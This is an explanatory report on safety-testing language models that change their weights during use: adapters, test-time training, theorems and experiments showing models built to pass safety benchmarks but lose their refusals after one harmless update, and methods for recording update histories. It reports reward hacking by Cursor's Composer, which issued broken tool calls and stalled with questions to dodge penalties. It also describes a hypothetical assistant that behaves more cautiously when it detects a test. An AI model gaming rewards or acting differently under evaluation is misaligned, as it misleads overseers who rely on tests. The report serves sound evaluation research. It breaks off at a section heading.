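# Evaluating AI models that update their weights in use: testing the learning procedure instead of one fixed model

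## What is deployed when a model learns while it answers

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers usually train the model, test it, and release it unchanged, so users get the same model that was tested. Test-time training instead updates the model's internal numbers before or while it answers, using data that become available when a query arrives. Developers therefore deploy a trained model together with a rule for changing it, and the version that answers a particular user may exist only briefly and for that user alone. An evaluation of such a system has to account for both the rule and the range of models it can produce.

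### Weights, gradient steps and adapters

The internal numbers are the model's weights, and θ stands for all of them. Leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025). Most of the weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers by which the model multiplies the vectors that represent text.

Training sets the weights through many small corrections. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For language models the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when p is close to one and grows large as p shrinks. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight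 a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Pretraining repeats the update over tens of trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning does the same with a much smaller and more specialised set of examples, starting from weights that already work.

Changing every weight for the sake of a few examples is expensive. It can also do harm: *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) warns that a full update on a single prompt easily leads to severe overfitting, in which the model fits that one text at the expense of everything else. The common remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W as it was and adds a correction:

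W' = W + γBA

B is a tall, narrow matrix, A is a short, wide one, and γ is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Training changes only B and A. The B and A pairs across the model make up the adapter, which an operator can store as a small separate file. Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly, unless someone has merged it into the original weights.

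### One query, step by step

The trained model before any update made in use is the base model. An adaptation procedure is the rule that turns the base model and some data into updated weights:

θ' = T(θ, D; λ)

D is the data, and the settings λ include the learning rate, the number of gradient steps, the size and placement of the adapter, and any random seed. The model that runs on θ' is called an adapted variant, and the data and circumstances that drive one run of the procedure are called its adaptation context.

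Suppose a user pastes in a forty-page contract and asks which party pays for a late delivery. Under the scheme in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, the system first attaches a fresh adapter whose product BA equals zero, so θ' starts identical to θ. It runs the user's text through the model, computes a loss on that text, and takes one gradient step on the adapter. The loss doesn't use a correct answer, because none is available yet. The adapted variant then writes the reply. When the next prompt arrives, the system sets the adapter back to zero, which is called a reset, and repeats the process.

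An operator could also keep the update. The second query would then start from θ' and the third from θ'', so the answer to one user's question could depend on what other users had asked. Much of the difficulty in testing such systems depends on whether the operator resets the weights or keeps the updates.

T need not involve gradient steps at query time. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a second network, called a hypernetwork, takes the query and predicts a probability distribution over possible LoRA updates. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different models, so a tester has to examine several of them to learn how the system handles that question. Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, proposes a hypernetwork that keeps revising the generated weights throughout a session, as the user supplies facts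 and corrections.

### Where the training data come from

Methods differ most in what they use as D, and that choice also settles who can influence an update.

The simplest source of training data is the prompt. Each token comes with its successor, so a long document can serve as a training set. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes a method that updates a small group of "fast weights" while the model reads. The training target is the model's own next hidden state, the internal vector it computes at the following position. On LongBench-v2, a set of questions about long documents, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B-v0.3's by 3.7, and it preserved performance on commonsense and knowledge tests. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses a matrix already present in ordinary language models as its fast weights: the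 final projection in each MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each position separately). Both methods work on models that were not designed to learn in use, so anyone who can download a tested model's weights can make it learn in use without the developer's involvement.

D can also consist of worked examples that resemble the task. A user may supply them, or the system may retrieve them from a collection or build them itself. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes QueST, a method that builds a small dataset conditioned on the query. QueST trains an adapter on this dataset for a set number of ordinary fine-tuning steps, keeping the base weights fixed, and then runs the original query on the adapted variant. If the examples come from a collection, anyone who can write to that collection can influence the weights.

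Finally, the data can be rewards that the model receives as it works. In this approach, called reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the gradient step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. D does not exist until the model has begun to act. A system could run many such rounds inside one hard problem. The fullest account from a commercial product is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which explains how Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor uses a slower variant, pooling rewards across many users and delivering the update in the next version of the model.

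Cursor's experience with Composer shows how a learning rule can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. The engineers caught the second problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward. Both problems arose from the interaction between the model and the reward rule, so a test of the starting weights would have been unlikely to find them.

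Updating a model's weights is different from what AI products usually call memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences. Features of this kind give the model extra text to read and leave its weights unchanged. An operator can read and delete that text, but a weight update is a large set of numbers that can't be read in the same way.

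### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

In January 2026, Fazl Barez set out the consequences for safety testing in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Barez writes that today's models go through four stages: training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. The other stages depend on freezing, though it attracts little attention. A government institute tests model M and reports on it, and the developer then deploys M. The report applies to the model people use because that model has the same weights as the one tested. Such a fixed set of weights is a snapshot. When the developer ships a new version, the institute can test again.

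A model that learns in service does not remain the model that was tested. The institute tests M, but users interact with M′, then M″, and so on. Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware and passes its tests. After release, some users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons such as authorised security testing. If the learning rule rewards user satisfaction, CodeBot learns that pushback usually comes from legitimate users, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though no one has attacked it. CodeBot might also learn about exploiting software flaws from security researchers discussing their work, or start behaving more cautiously whenever a query looks like a test. In each case the original report describes a model that no longer exists, so Barez says that evaluations of learning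 systems have a "half-life".

Repeated testing has two problems. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, points out that current evaluation methods cost too much to run continually. Chan and Barez both note that a system that learns from its interactions may also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer. How much this matters depends on quantities that Chan lists: the number of models, how often they update, and how large the updates are. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model and updates it every minute, which would produce 720,000 new sets of weights a day.

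CodeBot is a thought experiment, and Barez does not measure how quickly a real evaluation goes out of date. The argument also applies to updates that the system keeps. If the system resets after every query, nothing accumulates, and a report on the base model is as accurate after six months as on the first day. But that report covers the wrong model from the start, because no user ever gets an answer from the base model alone. Barez also observes that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern once it is in the weights. This is a serious worry for a model that has learned from months of conversations, but hardly one for an adapter that the system discards after a single reply.

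Some writers use one name for both situations. Lawfare, for instance, treats "test-time training" as another term for continual learning. The two overlap, but only continual learning requires updates that last.

### Which systems update their weights in use

In January 2026 Barez wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. Evidence from later that year still supports this for the leading general-purpose models. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes language models as "deployed as mostly static artifacts". In September, Hernández-Lobato assumed that a conventional model cannot learn from live interaction because its weights no longer change after training. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, also described continual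 learning as unsolved that month, in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. In November, Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) called text memory (notes, wikis and skill files) the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge. Engram sells training, so it has no commercial reason to overstate the role of text memory.

Barez notes that developers disclose little about how often they change the weights behind a product name, so it is hard to count exactly how many leading models have fixed weights. The evidence supports only the claim that most do.

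Since January, the change has come in narrower products, most clearly Cursor's. Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course, dates the company's announcement to March 2026. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, converts them into rewards, adjusts all the weights of its Composer model, and runs its evaluation suites to check for significant regressions. If it finds none, it releases the new version. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

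Composer learns from use, but Cursor still goes through all four of Barez's stages, only very fast. The weights stay fixed between releases, and each release gets some kind of test, but the pace leaves no time for slower evaluations. At one release every five hours, an outside evaluation that took a week would describe a version more than thirty releases old. The startup Trajectory updates its models once a week and keeps them static in between, according to *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, a WIRED article from May 2026.

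Other companies create a separate model for each customer. Engram, which launched in 2026 with $98 million in funding, trains pretrained models on each customer's information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. With fine-tuning services in general, the customer supplies D, the service runs T, and the customer's users get an adapted variant that the base model's developer may never have examined. Such a variant usually stays fixed once training ends, so someone could test it as a snapshot. Engram's founders want to go further and imagine everyone having a model "that's always training", according to *Memory and Continual Learning*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital.

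A system can also give different users different effective weights without any training at query time. Sara Hooker of Adaption Labs described one such technique to Fortune (2026), "on-the-fly merging", in which the system chooses from a set of pre-trained adapters to suit the question and leaves the core weights unchanged. A tester could in principle test every adapter in the set, which is impossible when each query creates a new one. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that MVTec, a maker of industrial vision software, has added a continual-learning feature so that inspection systems can adapt to changing production lines.

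Per-query gradient updates like those in the contract example are still mostly confined to research, and opinions differ on how long that will last. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based continual learning may be closer than commonly assumed, and that alignment research that assumes frozen weights is therefore vulnerable. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* reports results that are less encouraging for the technology. Its benchmark, ImprintBench, tests whether a system can absorb news events, changes to software interfaces and a user's evolving preferences, and then replace outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones and recognise what it does not know. Systems that retrain their weights and systems that look things up both failed in systematic ways.

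## Why tests of the base model cannot vouch for its adapted variants

No test of a base model's answers can show that the model will stay safe after a small update, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They also built language models that pass standard safety tests and then fail them after a single gradient step on harmless examples. Such a step barely moves any weight, but a model that refused to explain bomb-making before it may comply afterwards.

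### Alignment before and after an update

The proof defines alignment using a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), where x is a query and y is an answer that the model must not give to it. For example, x might be a request for a bomb recipe and y a working recipe. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O. This definition doesn't require the model to be useful, so a model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything would normally count as aligned. Safety benchmarks check static alignment on a sample of queries.

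Robust alignment is a stronger property than static alignment. A model is robustly aligned for a set of update data V if it remains statically aligned after one gradient step on V, whatever the step size α. (In the notation for adaptation procedures, V is the data D, and α is one of the settings λ.) A step of size zero changes nothing, so every robustly aligned model is also statically aligned. This leaves open whether every statically aligned model is robustly aligned and, if not, whether a tester could identify the robust ones from their answers.

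### One function, two sets of weights

Different weights can produce exactly the same function. The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row:

f(x) = w2·w1·x

Only the product of the weights affects the output. A balanced model with weights (w1, w2) = (1, 1) and a lopsided model with weights (10, 0.1) both return their input unchanged, so they give the same output for every query.

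Suppose we train each model for one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 on a single example, x = 1 with target 2, using half the squared error as the loss. Both models output 1, so each has an error of −1. By the chain rule, the gradient for w1 is the error times w2, and the gradient for w2 is the error times w1. Each weight therefore moves in proportion to the other, so in the lopsided model the large weight causes a large change in the small one.

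| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Output at x = 1 before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradients for w1 and w2 | −1 and −1 | −0.1 and −10 |
| Weights after the step | (1.1, 1.1) | (10.01, 1.1) |
| Output at x = 1 after the step | 1.21 | 11.011 |

The balanced model moves a little closer to the target. The lopsided model shoots past it, and its loss rises from 0.5 to about 40.6. In general, the output after the step is

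w1w2 + 0.1(w1² + w2²) + 0.01w1w2

The product w1w2 equals 1 in both models, so only the middle term differs. The sum w1² + w2² is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for the lopsided one, and it has no upper limit even when the product is fixed at 1. Someone could therefore choose weights that make the model output 1 before this training step and exactly 500 after it.

Real networks have the same freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the weight changes that leave a network's function intact, which exist in most common components. In the attention layers of a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), two matrices called the query and key projections affect the attention scores only through their product, so multiplying one by 10 and dividing the other by 10 doesn't change the model's answers. LoRA adapters have this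 property too, because the model uses only the product BA. If someone trains an adapter further, it may therefore respond to the next training step in many different ways, depending on how that product is split between B and A.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled paired attention matrices in 66 tests on individual layers of trained Transformer text classifiers. No predicted label changed, but the change that one gradient step would make to the matrices' product, estimated to first order, grew by a factor of 10 to 23.

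### The two theorems

The first theorem shows that static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and that no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. A black-box test here uses only the answers the model gives before the update. The theorem holds for any non-empty set O of forbidden pairs and any non-empty update set V, even if V is entirely harmless and unrelated to O.

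The proof generalises the two-weight example. It starts from a robustly aligned network and approximates it, as closely as desired, with a simpler network that ends in two linear layers, W1 followed by W2. It then inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse between the layers:

(W2A)(A⁻¹W1) = W2W1

The matrices cancel, so the rebuilt network gives the same answers as before to every query. Its gradients are different, however. After one step of size η on V, its answer to a chosen query x₀ is

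f_new(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄·x₀)W2SW2ᵀ − η(W1x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(W1x₀) + a constant

Here S = AAᵀ, and x̄ is the sum of the update examples, each weighted by the model's error on it. S measures the imbalance between the two layers' weights, as w1² and w2² did in the small example. Changing that balance could only raise the output when there was a single hidden unit, but with two or more it can raise or lower it. Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden value, some choice of A makes the new answer equal to it. Two networks can therefore give identical answers before the update even though only one stays aligned after it, and a tester who sees only those answers cannot tell them apart.

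The theorem requires a few conditions that fail only in special cases. For instance, the model must make some error on V, since otherwise the gradient is zero and the weights don't change. The proof also simplifies the update by changing only the last two layers and using squared error instead of the usual language-model loss, though according to the paper, the argument extends to other differentiable losses. More important for testers, the matrix A is fitted to one particular update set and step size, and the proof does not show that the same network would misbehave after a different update.

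Robust alignment is a strict standard because it must hold for every step size. After a step of size α, the balanced model in the example outputs (1 + α)², which reaches 11.011 when α is about 2.32. If 11.011 were a forbidden output, the balanced model would also fail, but at a step size that operators might never use. The proof, however, works for any given step size by finding a matrix that causes the failure at that size, so restricting the definition to the operator's real settings would not make black-box tests sufficient.

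The second theorem concerns how much misbehaviour a model can conceal, measured by the number of forbidden pairs it produces. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues state that with h hidden units, a single update can bring out any h − 1 forbidden answers at once. Each forbidden answer adds one equation that the matrix must satisfy, and a wider layer provides more unknowns for satisfying them. A layer with 4,096 hidden units could therefore conceal 4,095 forbidden answers, though the theorem doesn't imply that wide networks usually conceal any.

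### Language models that fail after one step

The theorems show that fragile networks exist, but give little evidence about whether anyone could make a fragile language model. Bakman and colleagues therefore trained fragile versions of two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They then gave the ordinary and fragile versions the same update, one gradient step of size 0.0001 on 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers.

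The researchers tested safety, honesty and privacy before and after the step. The safety score is the share of the models' replies to harmful requests that a classifier called Llama Guard judged safe. The honesty score is the share of factual questions the models answered correctly. The privacy score uses TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, and measures how much the models revealed of the material they were supposed to have forgotten. A high score is good for safety and honesty but bad for privacy.

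| Test | Ordinary 3B | Fragile 3B | Ordinary 7B | Fragile 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: AdvBench | 0.975 → 0.973 | 0.954 → 0.085 | 0.852 → 0.809 | 0.948 → 0.044 |
| Safety: HarmfulQA | 0.966 → 0.965 | 0.947 → 0.427 | 0.974 → 0.964 | 0.975 → 0.460 |
| Safety: Aegis2.0 | 0.970 → 0.970 | 0.929 → 0.543 | 0.960 → 0.954 | 0.954 → 0.542 |
| Honesty: TriviaQA | 0.588 → 0.582 | 0.549 → 0.062 | 0.635 → 0.672 | 0.614 → 0.126 |
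| Honesty: Natural Questions | 0.490 → 0.488 | 0.469 → 0.134 | 0.420 → 0.411 | 0.385 → 0.190 |
| Privacy: leakage | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 1.000 | 0.125 → 0.150 | 0.000 → 1.000 |

On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the fragile 3B model fell from 95 percent safe replies to under 9 percent after the update, while the ordinary 3B model stayed near 97 percent. Before the update, the fragile 7B model scored higher than the ordinary 7B model, so a customer choosing between them by AdvBench score would have picked the fragile one.

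The collapse doesn't seem to be an artefact of the classifier. When GPT-4o-mini rated the replies from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful), the fragile 3B model's average on AdvBench rose from 1.26 to 4.65. The update hadn't simply broken the model either. In the privacy experiment, the fragile 3B model's score on questions about real authors was 0.949 both before and after the step.

Testers may not know which data will drive the adaptation, so they need to know how far the failure carries over to other updates. A different sample from Alpaca triggered it almost as strongly as the original, with an AdvBench score of 0.094 for the 3B model. Dolly, another instruction collection, brought that score down to 0.223 but barely lowered the 3B model's honesty on TriviaQA, from 0.549 to 0.526. With GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the effect nearly vanished, as the AdvBench score was 0.923 and no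 private information leaked.

Updating on mathematics problems is not reliably safe, though. In a separate experiment, one GSM8K step of 0.001, ten times as large, raised the fragile 3B model's harmfulness rating on AdvBench from 1.03 to 4.85. Steps of 0.00001 were too small for the trick to work. The 3B model trained for that step size already looked unsafe before the update, with an AdvBench score of 0.54, and the step made no real difference.

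The failure persisted even as harmless training continued. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca examples, the fragile 3B model's AdvBench score was still only 0.185, and 200 steps on the other Alpaca sample brought it to 0.317. This training repaired some of the damage, but the model remained far less safe than it had looked at the start.

To test the second theorem, the researchers attached LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to the 3B model and had it memorise random sequences that would surface only after an update. A sequence counted if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 afterwards. The number of sequences the model could conceal grew roughly in proportion to the rank. The researchers describe this as growth with model scale, but they varied the size of the adapter on one model, so the experiment supports the narrower claim that a model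 can hide more when it has more trainable weights. That claim is still directly relevant to systems that adapt through LoRA, where the operator chooses the rank.

### Does this happen in ordinary models?

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that normal training produces such extreme fragility, and their ordinary models were stable at the main step size. The one clear exception was the ordinary 7B model, which broke down at a step size of 0.001. They call this a degenerate failure and give no scores for it in their main comparison of step sizes.

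Theory also gives some reason to expect ordinary training to avoid lopsided weights. In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved that when training steps are infinitesimally small, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers never changes. In the two-weight example, this difference is w1² − w2², which equals 0 for the balanced model and 99.99 for the lopsided one. Networks usually start with small weights of similar size, so such training would not turn one into the lopsided model. Larger steps can change the difference, but the step in the example reduced it only from 99.99 to 98.99.

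The theorem by Du and colleagues covers simpler networks and training methods than those behind current language models, but Kim's measurements of eight public models support the same conclusion. Their paired matrices needed rescaling by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance, while the lopsided model would need a factor of 10.

This makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule out sabotage. Kim's factors measure only the overall size of paired matrices, while the matrix A in the proof can also mix hidden units without making those sizes unusual. The fragile language models did not come from the A construction. An operator who downloads weights from an unfamiliar publisher therefore can't rely on checking the scales, and has more reason to worry than a developer who trained the base model in-house.

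Ordinary models show a milder fragility, which takes more than one gradient step to appear. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples for five passes, which is 25 steps at their batch size. They did the same with two versions that had received extra safety training. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaging the results over two runs.

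| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

Nobody had trained these models to be fragile, yet their scores before the update poorly predicted their scores afterwards. The two versions with extra safety training both scored zero before the update but differed by 26 percentage points after full fine-tuning. Under LoRA, the model with the worst score before the update had the best score afterwards. LoRA also gave less protection with more data, and after 5,000 examples the released model complied with 44.8 percent of harmful requests.

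Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause and found that the fine-tuned model still carried an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9 percent of the lost preference for refusing. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. If refusal depends on a small difference between these signals in the last layers, a modest update can plausibly turn refusal into compliance without changing most of what the model knows.

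Test-time training can have a similar effect. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used LoRA to train models on only the user's prompt. This raised the average share of harmful prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer in ten tries from 4 to 17 percent, although the larger models stayed near their starting rates.

### Testing after the update

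The impossibility result applies only to testers who see just the base model's answers. Someone who could read the weights of the two-weight network would immediately spot the lopsided model. But a language model has billions of weights, and Bakman and colleagues leave developing suitable tests for them to future work.

A simpler way around the theorem is to apply the update before asking the test questions. The tester can then examine the adapted variant as an ordinary snapshot, without predicting how the base model will respond to training. In the two-weight example, this test gives 11.011, where the tester expected a value near 1.21. For the fragile 3B model, it gives an AdvBench score of 0.085. The tester needs no insight into the weights and can use the same benchmarks as before.

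Researchers already test models after modifying them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can try every input, so the worst answer found in an ordinary test is only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. They propose that evaluators also modify the model's weights or internal activations. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that applies harmless and hostile updates to a model, then measures its safety and general ability. These projects use updates mainly as a stress test, whereas a system that adapts in use is updated as part of normal operation.

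Testing after an update gives evidence only about the updates the tester tried. The fragile 3B model gave 92 percent safe replies on AdvBench after being adapted on GSM8K with the standard step size, but an Alpaca update cut the figure to 9 percent. Someone who had tested only the GSM8K update might have approved the model. The number of steps also matters. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates in harmless fine-tuning may avoid the directions in weight space that affect safety, but the curvature of the loss then steers later updates into them. A safe result after one step is therefore weak evidence about a procedure that takes fifty. Testers can get more evidence by sampling many adapted variants, but a guarantee for every permitted update requires a proof.

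Whether the theorem applies to an evaluation also depends on the access the developer provides. If testers send questions to a live service that runs its adaptation procedure on every query, they are testing adapted variants, even though they see only text. If the developer gives them the base model with adaptation switched off, the theorem applies in full. And if the service keeps its updates, testers can't use a good result on today's weights to certify the weights after tomorrow's update.

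## Specifying the procedure and recording the updates behind each answer

A tester who wants to apply an update before asking the test questions must know which update to apply. A label such as "test-time training" or a count such as "two updates per query" provides almost none of this information. The tester needs a full specification of the adaptation procedure and a record of which updates the system had completed when it gave each answer.

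### What a specification has to fix

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, describes a procedure in enough detail for someone else to run it. The model learns from a long document as it reads. For the smallest model in the study, Saka made these choices:

| What to fix | Saka's choice |
|---|---|
| Base weights | Qwen3-1.7B, as released |
| Data that may drive an update | The document itself, in chunks of 128 tokens |
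| Weights that may change | The final projection of each MLP block in the last quarter of the layers |
| Update method | Plain gradient descent on the next-token loss |
| Strength | One step per chunk, with a learning rate of 0.01 |
| Timing | Score each chunk first, then update on it |
| Reset | Restore the original weights at the start of each document |

On 98 books, this procedure lowered the model's next-token loss by about 7 percent, and the loss fell on every book. Saka then changed one setting at a time on 20 of the books. The original settings lowered the loss by 0.219 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). Updating the first quarter of the layers instead of the last quarter raised the loss by 0.032. Taking four steps per chunk, with a cap on their size, lowered it by only 0.183.

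The same settings can also affect base models differently. At a learning rate of 0.01, Qwen3.5-4B got worse on all 12 books that Saka tried. The loss of Nemotron-Diffusion-8B, which generates text by a different method, rose from 9.3 to 41.6 on its first book.

The number format also affects which updates are kept. Most of the models stored their weights as 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to register changes of about one part in 10,000, so Saka kept a 32-bit copy of the weights that could change. An operator who followed the same recipe without that copy would lose small updates to rounding.

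Some procedures choose their own settings, such as the number of update steps. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (Wakayama, 2026) shows that a fixed number of steps can fail when prompts differ from the training data, and proposes choosing the number based on the prompt. The specification of such a system has to include the rule for choosing, because the number can change from prompt to prompt.

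The timing of updates needs to be specified just as carefully. In the evaluation of *GradLev* (2026), as in Saka's, the model scores text before learning from it, so the score measures how well it predicts text it has not yet trained on. In the contract example at the start of this report, the model instead updated on the prompt before answering. Either order can be reasonable, but the model answers with different weights in each case.

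A busy system may also run out of time to adapt. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine adaptation methods for image classifiers under 16 kinds of time limit and 15 kinds of image corruption. The method that usually did best without time limits was beaten in 211 of the 240 combinations. In some of these scenarios, the system adapted until it had used a set amount of computation and then stopped updating. A tester with unlimited time would therefore examine a different procedure from the one users get, unless the specification states the limit and what happens when the system reaches it.

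The reset rule can be just as complicated. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) report in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* that image classifiers that adapt for a long time accumulate errors until they assign every input to a few classes. Resetting all the weights at fixed intervals, such as every 1,000 steps, prevents this but discards useful learning. Lim and colleagues instead reset only the layers nearest the output, and only when predictions become unusually concentrated, so the timing of each reset depends on recent inputs.

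### Why "two updates" is not a description

Suppose two services read the forty-page contract and make two updates each, one on the first half and one on the second. The user's question depends on the late-delivery clause, which is in the second half. Service P answers after its first update, and Service Q answers after its second. Although both services make two updates, only Q has learned from the relevant clause when it answers.

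Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Update Counts*, a paper from Meta AI, present an evaluation framework for this problem called the Control Map. It starts from an update policy, which specifies an action at each opportunity t to update the model:

a_t = (g_t, x_t, ℓ_t, w_t, η_t)

Here g_t is the decision whether to update, x_t is the content to learn from, ℓ_t is the set of weights to change, w_t is the update method and η_t is its strength. The policy also sets how often opportunities to update arise, when they occur relative to the query, and when an update takes effect.

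The evaluator logs every completed update in order as the system runs. A tracing rule, which the evaluator must choose before seeing any scores, selects the updates that could have affected a given answer. On a shared server, for instance, the rule might drop updates to another customer's adapter. The ordered list of selected updates is the answer's update history. The history is (u1) for service P and (u1, u2) for service Q.

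Policies that look different can also produce the same history. Zhao and colleagues showed this on a 24-layer model with about 760 million weights, which updates a memory as it reads. They divided the layers into four groups of six. One group updated at every opportunity, one at every second, one at every fourth and one at every eighth. These four rates can be assigned to the groups in 24 ways, giving 24 schedules with the same nominal number of updates. The first opportunity comes after 16 tokens, so on shorter prompts all 24 schedules have the same empty history. The schedules produce four different histories on prompts of 16 to 31 tokens and 12 on prompts of 32 to 63 tokens. All 24 differ only on prompts of 64 tokens or more.

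Many standard test questions are shorter than that. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, no question separated all 24 schedules, and two schedules picked at random had the same history on two-thirds of the questions. Comparing schedules on PIQA would therefore mostly mean comparing a model with itself.

### How far apart two scores can be

This overlap between histories leads to a useful bound. Take two policies that start from the same weights and receive the same questions and random inputs. Let s be the share of questions on which their histories differ, and suppose that every score lies between a and b. Then

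|difference in average score| ≤ (b − a) × s

The proof is short for policies that involve no chance. If both policies have the same history on a question, the model answers from the same state, so the expected scores are equal. On any other question, the scores can differ by at most b − a. Averaging over all questions gives the bound. For policies that involve chance, Zhao and colleagues replace s with the total variation distance between the two distributions of questions and histories, which measures how little they overlap.

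They worked an example on SocialIQA, a set of 1,954 questions about social situations. They took a schedule and swapped the group that updates at every fourth opportunity with the group that updates at every eighth. The swap makes no difference until the fourth opportunity, and only one question was long enough to reach it. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so the two accuracies can differ by at most

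1 × 1/1,954 ≈ 0.000512

or 0.0512 percentage points. In the six swaps they examined, the measured difference was exactly zero. The model's internal scores changed on that one question, but its choice of answer did not.

A tester can calculate this bound before running the evaluation. For scores on SocialIQA to differ by one percentage point, for example, the histories would have to differ on at least 20 questions. Different histories don't guarantee different scores, however, and if the histories differ on every question, the bound allows any result. Scores with no upper or lower limit, such as log-probabilities, have no finite bound.

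The same reasoning would apply to the share of harmful requests that a model answers. If two configurations of a service had different histories on 1 percent of a test set, their rates of harmful compliance could differ by at most one percentage point. This limit on the average difference wouldn't make the answers in that 1 percent safe, and a single dangerous answer might matter more than the average.

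### When the record is incomplete

The guarantee depends on a tracing rule that captures every way the policy can affect the score. Zhao and colleagues built a toy system with 1,000 questions to show what happens when the rule misses one. In one version, the two policies have different recorded histories on 10 questions, while a cache missing from the record changes the score on another 50. The bound based on the record is 1 percentage point, but the true difference is 6. The bound failed in all 12 versions in which the hidden cache affected scores, and held again once the researchers included the cache in the history.

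AlphaEdit, a method for inserting facts into a model, has hidden state of this kind because it carries a cache from one edit to the next. The researchers' first implementation cleared the cache at every edit, so it did not run AlphaEdit as intended. They noticed the error before looking at the results, threw out the runs and fixed the code. A log that listed only the edits would probably have looked the same for both versions.

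Zhao and colleagues also tested their tracing code on a very small language model with random weights. The code calculated the expected value of s and rejected all 16 records that they had deliberately corrupted. This test shows that the code handles known paths correctly, but not that it would find unknown ones. For the published editing methods, they recorded calls to the editing software but not the steps inside it.

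The paper offers a partial remedy for an incomplete record. If a tester can put an upper limit on the combined effect of everything missing, that limit can be added to the bound. On SocialIQA, allowing one percentage point for missing influences would raise the bound from 0.0512 to 1.0512 points. But the paper gives no measured value for this allowance, so a tester would have to justify one from knowledge of the software.

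### When the order of updates matters

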